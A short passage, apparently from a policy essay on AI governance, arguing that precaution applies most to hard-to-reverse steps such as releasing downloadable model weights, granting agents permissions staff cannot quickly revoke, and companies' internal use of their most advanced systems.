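These are reasons to apply precaution selectively. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, so releasing a model for download should require stronger evidence. So should giving agents permissions that staff could not quickly revoke. For risks that are hard to reverse, IRGC's precaution-based strategy of containment and small, reversible steps is still sound. But it has to begin inside the company, because developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing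 them, and Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use.
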